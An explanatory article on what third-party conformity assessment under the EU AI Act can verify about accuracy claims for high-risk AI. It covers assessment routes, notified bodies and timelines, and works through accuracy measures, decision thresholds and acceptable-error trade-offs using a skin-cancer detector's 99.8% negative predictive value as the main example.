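# What third-party conformity assessment can verify about accuracy claims for high-risk AI

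## What is third-party conformity assessment, and which AI systems must undergo it?

Conformity assessment is the process of showing whether a product, system or organisation meets specified requirements. It is first-party if the maker does the checking, and third-party if an organisation independent of both maker and buyer does it. Toasters, lifts and pacemakers all go through some form of conformity assessment before companies may sell them in the European Union, and the AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends the practice to artificial intelligence. The Act places strict requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, including an "appropriate level of accuracy". The provider, the organisation that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must show before sale that the system meets these requirements. Whether a third party checks the evidence depends on what the system is for.

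The Act follows the New Legislative Framework, the common template for EU product law since 2008, in which the law sets only broad goals, known as essential requirements, and European standards bodies work out the detail. The European Commission describes the AI Act the same way in its draft request for standards, with harmonised standards supplying the technical means of meeting the Act's requirements. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, its system is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers. Where standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" that serve the same purpose.

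At the end of the process, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which allows the product to circulate throughout the single market. A guide for providers from AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, describes the mark as an indicator of conformity, not a test of it. The provider applies the mark itself, whether or not a third party assessed the system. If a third party took part, its identification number appears next to the mark, so buyers can check for that number to see whether an outsider examined the system.

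### The requirements, and some terms from machine learning

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act contain the requirements for high-risk systems:

- Article 9: the provider must run a risk management process over the system's whole life, to find and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
- Article 10: the data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.
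- Article 11: the provider must draw up technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date.
- Article 12: the system must automatically keep logs of events while it runs.
- Article 13: the provider must give deployers (the organisations that use the system, such as hospitals or employers) instructions that let them interpret its output and use it properly.
- Article 14: the design must allow people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use.
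- Article 15: the system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout its life.

Articles 10 and 15 presuppose a particular way of testing. Take a program that flags possible tumours on chest X-rays. Its developer collects, say, 10,000 old images and asks radiologists to mark the ones that show a tumour. Those marks are the reference labels, the answers that the developer will treat as correct. The developer then splits the collection. About 8,000 images become training data: the program adjusts its internal settings, of which there may be millions, until its outputs match the labels. The other 2,000 form the test set. The developer keeps them out of training, runs the finished program on them and counts how often its output agrees with the labels. (Many developers also set aside a portion, the validation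 data, for choosing between versions of the program along the way.)

The split matters because a program with that many adjustable settings can more or less memorise its training images, and may then score almost perfectly on them but do badly on the next patient. A score on the test set is a better guide to new cases, provided that the test images resemble those cases and the labels are right. The score measures agreement with the labels, which may be wrong because radiologists make mistakes.

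The Act defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" of the system before it goes on the market. Here "independent" does not mean that the evaluator must come from outside the provider, because the definition concerns the data. A provider's own engineers can run the test, and they usually do.

### Which systems go to which assessor

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A system can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law governing that product already requires a third-party assessment.

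Article 43 matches each kind of system to a procedure. The European Commission's *Article 43* page has the original wording, but its paragraph on products is out of date, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced it. That law, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, also moved the dates. With its changes, the routes are these:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
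|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications and opts for internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions | As above, but a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other Annex III uses, such as hiring, credit and education | The provider alone (internal control) | 2 December 2027 |
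| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law prescribes, normally a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments under EU law. Most are private companies, and the provider pays them.

Internal control is the only procedure for seven of the eight areas in Annex III. The provider checks that its quality management system (its documented procedures for matters such as design, testing and data handling) meets the Act's requirements. It compares its technical documentation with Articles 9 to 15, and verifies that its development process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale are consistent with that documentation. Then it signs the declaration. Most high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product therefore do not require third-party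 assessment. For example, the advertised accuracy of a program that ranks job applicants may be correct, but the law does not require anyone outside the vendor to check it before an employer buys the program. Public authorities can investigate once the system is on the market. A provider may also choose to hire an outside auditor, though the auditor's opinion has no standing under Article 43.

A system in these areas is exempt even from internal control if it poses no significant risk and, for instance, only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. The Act does not treat such a system as high-risk. The Commission can also move any of the seven areas to the notified-body procedure, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

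Biometrics is the exception within Annex III. The area covers remote identification (such as picking a face out of a crowd), sorting people into categories by their biometric data, and emotion recognition. Providers of these systems can choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Those that have applied only part of a standard must use a notified body, as must those whose systems have no standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management; the rest are still in development. If nothing changes by December 2027, every provider of a biometric system will need a notified body.

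Under the special rule for police, migration and asylum use, a public authority replaces the private assessor. The rule applies only to biometric systems, so a program that helps police weigh evidence without using biometrics stays under internal control. In 2026 the European Union made the Commission's AI Office responsible for any third-party assessment the Act requires when a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, or when a system forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission must entrust the assessment to a notified body.

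### AI inside regulated products

For products, the Act adds its requirements to an assessment that the manufacturer already faces. A diagnostic program that needs a notified body under medical-device law therefore goes through one combined examination. The rigour of that examination varies by product. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), by staff at Germany's national accreditation body, maps the procedures that each product law allows. It covers the Act as it stood before the amendment. EU product law has eight standard procedures, or modules, and the paper finds all eight in use among the laws that the Act relies on. Several involve no audit of the manufacturer's quality management system, which is central to the Act's own notified-body procedure. The new Article 43 addresses this gap, at least on paper, by adding an assessment of the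 quality management system to the product route.

Another of their objections still applies after the amendment. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law already requires third-party assessment. Legislators set those requirements with the product's older risks in mind, and adding AI to a previously harmless product may make it more dangerous without changing its legal class. The results can be odd for custom-made medical devices, nearly all of which are exempt from third-party assessment (the exception is the highest-risk implants). The exemption includes software that a developer makes to order for decisions on which a patient's life depends. The product route therefore does not make the AI in exempt devices high-risk.

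Even high-risk products do not always need assessment by a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. The amended Act keeps that option, but only for manufacturers that have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

Machinery no longer falls under this arrangement. The European Union moved the Machinery Regulation into the part of Annex I that already held vehicles and aviation, where the Act's requirements apply only through each sector's own rules. The Commission must now add AI requirements to machinery law that reflect those in the Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. An industrial robot with a high-risk AI safety component should therefore face a requirement similar to the Act's accuracy requirement, but under machinery law. The rules for medical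 devices may also change, because a reform of medical-device law is before the European Parliament. On 3 December 2026 the TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV testing companies, warned that the reform's exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members sell independent assessments, so they have a stake in the outcome.

### When the rules apply

The original dates were August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for AI in products. The amendment postponed the first by sixteen months and the second by a year, partly because standards and national arrangements for conformity assessment were late, according to its preamble. As of December 2026, therefore, no provider has been legally required to put a high-risk system through any of these procedures.

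The Act applies to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are the exception, and their providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A system that has been assessed needs a new assessment if it is substantially modified. Changes that the provider planned in advance and described in the technical documentation, such as those in a system that keeps learning in use, do not count as substantial.

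### How an organisation becomes a notified body, and how many exist

An organisation that wants to assess AI systems applies to the notifying authority of its member state. The authority examines its competence and independence, designates it, and notifies the Commission and the other member states, which is why it is called a notified body. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Notification* that only notified bodies may perform third-party assessments under the Act. The Commission lists them in a public database called NANDO.

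Assessors usually prove their competence through accreditation, in which a national accreditation body attests that they meet a standard for assessors. For the Act's own notified-body procedure, the European association of accreditation bodies recommends EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the association chose it over the standard for auditors of management systems because the procedure also includes an assessment of technical documentation. Accreditation is not compulsory, and under the European Union's *Article 29*, an applicant without a certificate can submit other documentary evidence. A body may assess only the types of system for which it holds a designation. A new annex lists codes for these types, including emotion recognition, machine learning on images and video, and generative AI.

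Indirect evidence suggests that no bodies, or very few, hold one at the end of 2026. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, wrote in May 2026 that designation procedures could not start until further EU and national legislation was in place, perhaps in early 2027. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine of the 27 member states that had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority by mid-June 2026, almost a year after the deadline. Six had named neither. Germany's implementing law cleared the upper house of its parliament only in July, and *KI-MIG* (2026), from the testing companies' association TÜV-Verband, still called for notification processes to match.

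A body already notified under a product law, such as medical-device law, may also assess the AI requirements, provided that the authority that notified it has checked it against some of the Act's criteria for independence and competence. Such bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act itself, so for a while the number of AI Act designations will understate how many bodies can do the work. Biometrics has no comparable pool of existing assessors, and its deadline comes first. If designations begin in early 2027, there will be less than a year to appoint the bodies and complete the first assessments before the December deadline.

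Commercial certification is moving faster. The TÜV companies presented a joint AI certification programme in November 2026, after a pilot, according to the TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. Such a certificate may give a buyer some information about a system, but it can replace a notified body's assessment only if the issuing company is designated under the Act and has followed the Act's procedure.

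## What does an accuracy claim assert?

An accuracy claim is a provider's statement of how well its system performs a task. HealthLeaders' *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (2025), an Associated Press story, carried a typical one. The British company Skin Analytics had won regulatory approval for DERM, software that assesses photographs of skin lesions, and the headline put its accuracy "in ruling out cancer" at 99.8%. That sounds almost perfect, but nobody can check it without knowing six things:

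- the task: what the system is supposed to do, and what counts as doing it
- the measure: what the percentage is a percentage of
- the decision threshold: how suspicious a case must look before the system raises an alarm
- the population: whose cases the provider tested, and how common the condition is among them
- the reference labels: who or what decided the right answers
- the uncertainty: how far the figure might move if the provider drew another sample of the same size

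A different choice on any of these can change the percentage a great deal while the software stays the same.

### Five measures and one example

Suppose that doctors photograph 10,000 skin lesions, of which 20 are melanomas, the most serious form of skin cancer. A program labels each lesion "melanoma" or "benign" (which here just means anything other than melanoma). A melanoma that the program flags is a true positive (TP), and one that it misses is a false negative (FN). A benign lesion that it clears is a true negative (TN), and one that it flags is a false positive (FP), or false alarm. The common measures are ratios of these four counts:

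- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all answers that are right.
- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of melanomas that the program finds.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of benign lesions that it clears.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) = TN / (TN + FN), the share of all-clears that are right.

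A program that answers "benign" every time misses all 20 cancers in a set of 10,000 lesions. It is correct for the other 9,980, so its accuracy is 99.8%. Its NPV, the share of its "benign" answers that are correct, is also 99.8% because it gives no other answer.

A program with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity finds 19 of the 20 melanomas but also raises 998 false alarms, which lower its accuracy to 90%. A buyer who compared the two programs on accuracy alone would choose the useless one. However, only 19 of the better program's 1,017 alarms, or about 2%, are correct.

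That 2% depends heavily on the population. In a specialist clinic where 1,000 of the 10,000 lesions are melanomas, the same program would find 950 of them and raise 900 false alarms, so about 51% of its alarms would be correct.

| Measure | Always "benign", 20 melanomas | Better program, 20 melanomas | Better program, 1,000 melanomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 95% | 95% |
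| Specificity | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| PPV | undefined (no alarms) | 1.9% | 51.4% |
| NPV | 99.8% | 99.99% | 99.4% |

If p is the prevalence (the share of cases that have the condition), the two predictive values follow from the other measures:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

NPV = (specificity × (1 − p)) / (specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p)

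Sensitivity and specificity carry over better from one hospital to another because their formulas do not include prevalence. They can still shift if the hospitals see different kinds of cases. A clinic that sees mostly advanced melanomas, which are easier to recognise, will record a higher sensitivity than one that sees mostly early ones.

Machine-learning papers usually call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision", and they often combine several measures into one score. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). With 20 melanomas in the sample, the better program has a balanced accuracy of 92.5% and an F1 under 4%. With 1,000 melanomas, its F1 rises to about 67% and its balanced accuracy does not change. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues,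 2026) argues for reporting the component measures separately, because a combined score hides how much weight its author gave to each kind of error. An outsider who sees only an F1 of 4% cannot tell whether the program misses cancers or raises false alarms.

### The decision threshold

Most such programs give each lesion a score, such as one between 0 and 1, and the provider picks the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. If the better program's provider lowered the threshold until the program caught all 20 melanomas, specificity might drop to 70%, which would triple false alarms from 998 to 2,994. Raising the threshold until specificity reached 98% would cut false alarms to about 200, but the program might then find only 16 melanomas. The choice between these settings depends on how many needless appointments are acceptable to avoid missing one cancer, which a test cannot determine.

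One popular measure avoids the choice altogether. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion, counting ties as half:

AUROC = P(melanoma scores higher) + ½ × P(equal scores)

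A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. The program that always answers "benign" gives every lesion the same score, so it also gets 0.5. AUROC is useful for comparing programs during development. But a hospital runs the program at a single threshold, and AUROC does not measure how many melanomas the program misses at that threshold.

The same product can look excellent or poor depending on which measure is quoted. AJMC's *AI-based smartphone app proves reliable in diagnosis of melanoma* reports on a study in which doctors found 21 melanomas. The app's AUROC was 0.960, its sensitivity 95.2%, its specificity 84.5%, its PPV 35.9% and its NPV 99.5%. An advertisement could truthfully quote the 99.5%, even though nearly two in three of the app's alarms were false.

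### What the 99.8% figure measured

Medical Brief's *First AI skin cancer detector approved in Europe* (2025) compares DERM's "99.8% accuracy in ruling out cancer" with 98.9% for dermatologists. Both figures appear in NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper by the consultancy Edge Health, as negative predictive values for melanoma. Skin Analytics' summary of the white paper, also titled *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), labels them correctly. By the time the figures appeared in Medical Brief, "negative predictive value" had become "accuracy" and "melanoma" had become "cancer".

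The white paper gives the counts needed to calculate the other measures. It covers 33,693 lesions from ten NHS hospital pathways, 835 of them melanomas. DERM labelled 776 of the melanomas as melanoma and missed 59. It correctly ruled out melanoma in 26,885 of the other lesions and wrongly labelled 5,973 as melanoma. Sensitivity was therefore 92.9%, specificity 81.8% and PPV 11.5%. Accuracy in the ordinary statistical sense was 82.1%.

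NPV was a reasonable measure to choose. The NHS wanted to know whether the software could safely send people home without a dermatologist looking at their lesion, and for that decision the reliability of an all-clear matters most. But 2.5% of these lesions were melanomas, so a program that always answered "benign" would have had an NPV of 97.5%, compared with the software's 99.8%. About one lesion in 40 was a melanoma overall, and about one in 457 among those the software cleared. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues open their paper with this app, and object that a program that always answers "benign" could score about as high, since melanoma is extremely rare in the general population. They are right that a high NPV can be uninformative on its own, but hospitals used the software on referred patients, among whom melanoma was common enough that such a program would have scored lower than the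 software did.

Several other items on the list also affect the figure. If the system must rule out squamous cell carcinoma as well as melanoma, the white paper's NPV drops to 99.6% and its specificity to 62.5%. McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, in *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, report a similar gap for what appears to be the same product, with an NPV of 99.9% for melanoma and 99.5% for all skin cancers. Sensitivity also depends on what counts as a miss. DERM flagged 19 of its 59 missed melanomas as some other suspicious lesion, so a dermatologist would still have seen them. If the task is to send melanomas to a dermatologist rather than to identify them, sensitivity rises to 95.2%.

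The population was people a doctor had already referred. According to NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*, a notice from the body that evaluates treatments for the NHS, about 6% of urgent skin referrals turn out to be cancer. The 99.8% does not carry over to someone photographing a mole at home. The labels combined clinicians' diagnoses with laboratory results, so for some lesions "not melanoma" means that a clinician judged them harmless, possibly wrongly.

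An earlier result for the software illustrates the uncertainty. Medical Xpress' *AI software shows significant improvement in skin cancer detection, new study shows* (2023) reported a "100% detection rate for melanoma", which meant 59 out of 59. A system that catches 94% of melanomas in the long run could score 59 out of 59 by chance. The dermatologists' 98.9% is also uncertain, because it comes from the two published studies with a similar share of melanomas, which together contained only 47.

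Comparisons between vendors can go wrong in the same way. In DermEngine's *Can AI help skin cancer pathways maintain high sensitivity* (2026), a rival vendor advertises 99.3%. That figure is the sensitivity for all skin cancers (296 out of 298) in a sample where 29% of lesions were cancerous. A buyer can't tell which product is better by comparing it with DERM's 99.8%.

### What the law makes a provider state

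Article 15(3) of the EU AI Act requires the provider to declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act gives no number for it.

The AI Act does not define "accuracy", but it defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which asks the European standards bodies to write the harmonised standards, similarly defines accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed. It warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which is only one of several possible metrics. ICCL, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, complained in 2022 that the draft Act wrongly relied on accuracy metrics, and considers that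 this wording fixed the problem. The broad definition stops a provider from treating statistical accuracy as the whole requirement, but it also leaves the provider to choose the measure.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for use to state the system's intended purpose and the level of accuracy, including its metrics, that the provider tested and that deployers can expect. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for particular groups of people. Recital 74 adds that providers should communicate performance clearly and without misleading statements. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but impose no duties of their own. Even so, a provider that wrote "99.8% accuracy in ruling out cancer" in its instructions, when it meant the negative predictive value for melanoma, would have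 trouble defending the phrase.

The technical documentation under Annex IV goes further, though authorities and notified bodies see it and buyers normally do not. As adopted, the annex requires the provider to describe its test procedures and the main characteristics of its test data, list its metrics, and explain why they suit the system. The documentation must also state the overall expected accuracy for the intended purpose and the accuracy for specific persons or groups on whom the system is intended to be used, and include signed and dated test reports.

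Compared with the six items, these duties leave gaps:

| Item | Instructions for use | Technical documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Intended purpose | Intended purpose |
| Measure | Accuracy metrics | Metrics, and why they suit the system |
| Decision threshold | Not named | Not named |
| Population | Groups and test data, "when appropriate" | Test data, and accuracy for particular groups |
| Reference labels | Not named | Labelling procedures, but only for training data |
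| Uncertainty | Not named | Not named |

An assessor can still ask about the missing items, because the documentation has to demonstrate that the system meets the requirements, and a sensitivity figure without a threshold does little to show that. But a provider that leaves these items out has not clearly omitted anything on the list. Smaller companies may have to supply less detail, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets them provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

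The duty to report accuracy by group also needs care, because the provider chooses that measure too. The NHS white paper gives an NPV of 100% for 976 lesions on the two darkest of six skin types, against 99.8% for lighter skin. Melanoma is rarer on dark skin, so a program that never flagged anything might score nearly as well. To learn whether the software recognises melanoma on dark skin, a reader would need its sensitivity for that group and the number of melanomas used to calculate it.

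### Accuracy, robustness and consistency

Article 15 mentions accuracy and robustness together, but they need separate tests. Accuracy is how well the system performs under stated conditions, and robustness is how well that performance holds up when conditions get worse. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that "robust" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. "Our melanoma detector is robust" specifies neither. An assessor can test the claim that "sensitivity falls by no more than two percentage points when the photograph is slightly out of focus", once the provider has defined "slightly".

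Robustness is of little use without accuracy. The program that always answers "benign" is perfectly robust, because no blur, bad lighting or deliberate tampering will change its answer. For that reason, Tamponi and colleagues treat performance under normal conditions as the baseline and measure robustness as the drop from it. In the Act, Article 15(4) covers errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, while Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, covers attempts to manipulate the system. Researchers often call both "robustness", either "natural" or "adversarial", so a provider's robustness figure may refer to either.

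Article 15 also requires consistency over the lifecycle, so an accuracy claim has to cover performance over time. A system that is accurate when tested and robust to blurred images might still decline over the years as hospitals buy new cameras or doctors refer different patients. Some measures change even if the system performs exactly as before. If general practitioners started to refer only the most suspicious lesions, prevalence would rise and NPV would fall, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged. A provider that promises consistent accuracy therefore has to say which measure it expects to stay constant.

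### Rewriting a vague claim

"99.8% accurate in ruling out cancer" becomes checkable when someone fills in the missing items. With the white paper's figures, it might read:

> Ten NHS hospital pathways used DERM on 33,693 skin lesions between April 2022 and January 2024. Of these, 835 (2.5%) were melanomas, according to clinicians' diagnoses and laboratory results. Of the lesions that DERM did not label as melanoma, 99.8% were not melanoma (95% confidence interval 99.7% to 99.8%). DERM labelled 92.9% of the melanomas as melanoma (91.0% to 94.6%) and did not apply that label to 81.8% of the other lesions (81.4% to 82.2%).

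The provider would still need to add the decision threshold. Four versions of the software contributed to these results, so the provider should ideally give the threshold and the figures for each version.

Outside medicine, the task a system performs often takes more work to define. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes hiring software that extracts information from CVs, scores each applicant against the job description and produces a shortlist for a human recruiter. "92% accurate" could mean that the software copies 92% of job titles correctly, or that its shortlist agrees with a recruiter's in 92% of cases. It could also mean that 92% of the people it recommended did well in the job, which the provider could check only for applicants who were hired. These are claims about three different tasks, each with its own reference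 labels.

A buyer can use the longer version of the DERM claim to estimate the NPV for a particular clinic. If 10% of the lesions referred there are melanomas, and the lesions otherwise resemble those in the NHS data, the stated sensitivity and specificity imply an NPV of about 99.0%. Roughly one in 100 lesions that the software cleared would then be a melanoma, more than four times the rate underlying the 99.8% figure.

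## Who decides how accurate is accurate enough?

A complete accuracy claim still doesn't show whether the figure is good enough. DERM recognised 92.9% of the melanomas in the NHS evaluation, and the AI Act sets no minimum to compare that with. The provider decides first, since it must design the system to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". Where the law requires a notified body, that body can refuse a certificate if it finds the accuracy too low. A market surveillance authority can object once the system is on sale.

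Lawmakers deliberately left a numerical accuracy threshold out of the Act, because essential requirements set only broad goals. Those requirements should still be precise enough for authorities to judge compliance when no standard exists. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues accept that this approach has worked in many traditional sectors, but they expect more trouble with "appropriate" accuracy, which depends on what the system is for and whom its errors could harm. The Act covers tumour detectors, programs that rank job applicants and safety components in electricity grids, and no single error rate would suit all of them. Under Recital 74, the level should also reflect the state of the art, but the recital gives no figure.

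### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a provider makes four choices before it can call a system accurate enough: which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what score to accept. Each involves a value judgement because it gives some errors or some people more weight than others.

One way to make the weighting explicit is to count every missed melanoma as equal to some number of false alarms, U, and add up the errors:

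Total cost = U × missed melanomas + false alarms

The table applies this to the earlier example of 10,000 lesions with 20 melanomas. The lowest cost in each column is in bold.

| Setting | Missed | False alarms | U = 1 | U = 100 | U = 500 | U = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "benign" | 20 | 0 | **20** | 2,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| High threshold | 4 | 200 | 204 | **600** | 2,200 | 12,200 |
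| Middle threshold | 1 | 998 | 999 | 1,098 | **1,498** | 3,998 |
| Low threshold | 0 | 2,994 | 2,994 | 2,994 | 2,994 | **2,994** |

Plain accuracy corresponds to U = 1, because it counts every error the same, and at U = 1 the program that never finds a melanoma scores best. A provider that judges its system on accuracy alone is therefore treating a missed cancer as no worse than any other error, probably without meaning to. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that some people would reject any value of U, since it weighs a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. That is a serious objection, but a provider that declines to name a value still makes the trade-off. If it sells the program at the middle threshold, it is acting as if U were between about 270 and 2,000, because outside that range another row of the table would have a lower weighted total of errors.

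A combined score can also weight some measures more heavily than others. The general form of the F1 score has a parameter, β, that sets the relative weight of precision and recall. Because its effect is not linear, a provider that knows its priorities may still struggle to choose the right β, and an outsider will struggle to infer those priorities from β. A weighted sum is easier to interpret. A provider that reports every measure separately still has to decide which matter most, because it needs a minimum for each one and must choose which minimums to make stricter.

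Choosing the test data also involves value judgments. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics, such as age or sex, the same in the test set as in the whole collection, and someone has to decide which characteristics to include. Two sexes, six skin types and four age bands make 48 groups, and the 835 melanomas in the NHS evaluation would average about 17 per group, with far fewer on dark skin. A provider will normally have to merge or drop some groups, and a weakness in one of those may go unnoticed.

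The acceptance threshold is the lowest score at which the provider will release the system, and it is separate from the decision threshold. It is the most openly moral of the four choices because setting it means deciding how much harm is tolerable. The provider also has to decide whether every group must reach the threshold, and whether the measured score or the lower end of its confidence interval has to meet it.

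### What an assessor can reject

None of this leaves an assessor helpless. Article 9(8) of the Act requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. An assessor can therefore hold a provider to its own threshold, and can object to the threshold itself on several grounds:

- The system does no better than a trivial rule, such as always answering "benign".
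- The measure conflicts with the provider's risk analysis. If that analysis describes a missed melanoma as potentially fatal, a measure that treats it like a needless appointment is unsuitable.
- The provider set the threshold after it saw the results. Test reports must carry a date, so an assessor can check the order of events.
- The test was too small to show that the system passed. If the minimum sensitivity is 95% and the system finds 96 of 100 melanomas, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to 99%.
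- One group falls below the threshold and the provider has no explanation.
- A comparable product makes fewer errors of both kinds on the same cases.

A range of settings is still defensible, because none of the three thresholds in the table both finds more melanomas and raises fewer false alarms than another. An assessor can work out what value of U a provider's choice implies and ask the provider to justify it. The assessor might reasonably refuse a value of 2 for a cancer test. But no measurement can show that a U of 500 is right and 1,500 is wrong, and two competent notified bodies could disagree about a borderline case.

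Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work" across uses as different as those in the Act. Their argument is convincing for the Act as a whole but weaker for any one use. A public body could set a minimum sensitivity for software that sends patients home without a dermatologist seeing them. The minimum would still reflect a value judgement, but the public body would make that judgement openly and apply it to every vendor.

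### Yardsticks for the threshold

Without an official accuracy threshold, a provider needs something to compare its system with. Human performance is the obvious candidate, but people differ, so the provider has to say whether it means the average dermatologist or the best one. If it uses several measures, it must also say whether the system has to outperform the dermatologist on all of them. The human figure may also rest on few cases, as the dermatologists' 98.9% did.

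Comparing the system with the existing procedure is often more useful, because it takes account of the system's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while everyone else sees a general practitioner, who refers suspicious lesions. Software that replaces the dermatologists' check-ups should outperform the dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to the general practitioner, lower accuracy may be enough. Even a system that is less accurate than the current procedure can be worth using for triage, if it gets scarce appointments to the patients who most need them. But people may find it harder to contest a machine's decision than a doctor's, which is a reason to require higher accuracy from the machine.

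Recital 74 uses the state of the art as a yardstick, which helps an assessor spot avoidable errors. If competing products miss half as many melanomas at the same false-alarm rate, the provider should explain why its own product misses more. This comparison works only if the products were tested on similar cases, and vendors' published figures rarely make that possible to establish. It also fails when the whole field is poor, since the best available system for reading emotions from faces might still be too unreliable to use on job applicants.

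When nobody has performed a task before, the provider can only base the required accuracy on how much harm is tolerable. The provider estimates how many errors the system will make and how they will affect people. At the middle threshold, the program in the table would miss about ten melanomas in every 100,000 lesions. An assessor can check that arithmetic and whether the provider has considered what happens to those ten patients. Whether ten misses are acceptable is a value judgment, and under the Act the provider makes it first.

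### What the standards settle

Harmonised standards could narrow the provider's discretion. The European Commission first asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards in 2023, and its revised 2025 request covers Articles 10 to 15, quality management and conformity assessment. By December 2026, the Commission had cited one of the resulting standards, EN 18286. It did so on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

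EN 18286 concerns the provider's organisation. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes the draft as designed to cover all of Article 17, the Act's article on quality management systems. The public draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), has clauses on identifying the applicable legal requirements and determining the scope of the management system. A provider that follows the standard gains a presumption that it complies with Article 17.

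An assessor who confirms this can conclude that the provider has an orderly way of planning tests, recording results and correcting faults. That makes the provider's figures more credible, because a threshold written down before testing is harder to change afterwards. But two companies could follow the same procedures equally well and sell melanoma detectors that find 95% and 75% of cases. Because a management-system certificate covers the procedures, a buyer could not use it to determine which detector finds more cases.

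Many companies advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in 2023, but it has even less force under the Act. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had examined the standard and found it unsuitable for meeting Article 17, which covers quality management. It cited "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, while ISO's management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty, which can include uncertainty about a company's own goals. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore creates no presumption of compliance with Article 17, and it does not certify accuracy either.

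The standard that matters most for accuracy, prEN 18229-2, is still a draft. CEN and CENELEC intend it to explain how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics, and what to document. An assessor could use it to conclude that a provider had measured performance by a recognised method. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think it is unlikely to set acceptable error rates, because European standards bodies usually avoid hard moral questions and experts have not agreed on thresholds for most uses. Existing international standards on software testing and machine-learning evaluation are also mostly about procedure. Two technical reports in preparation, on computer vision and language tasks, will be more specific, but the researchers do not expect them to set thresholds either.

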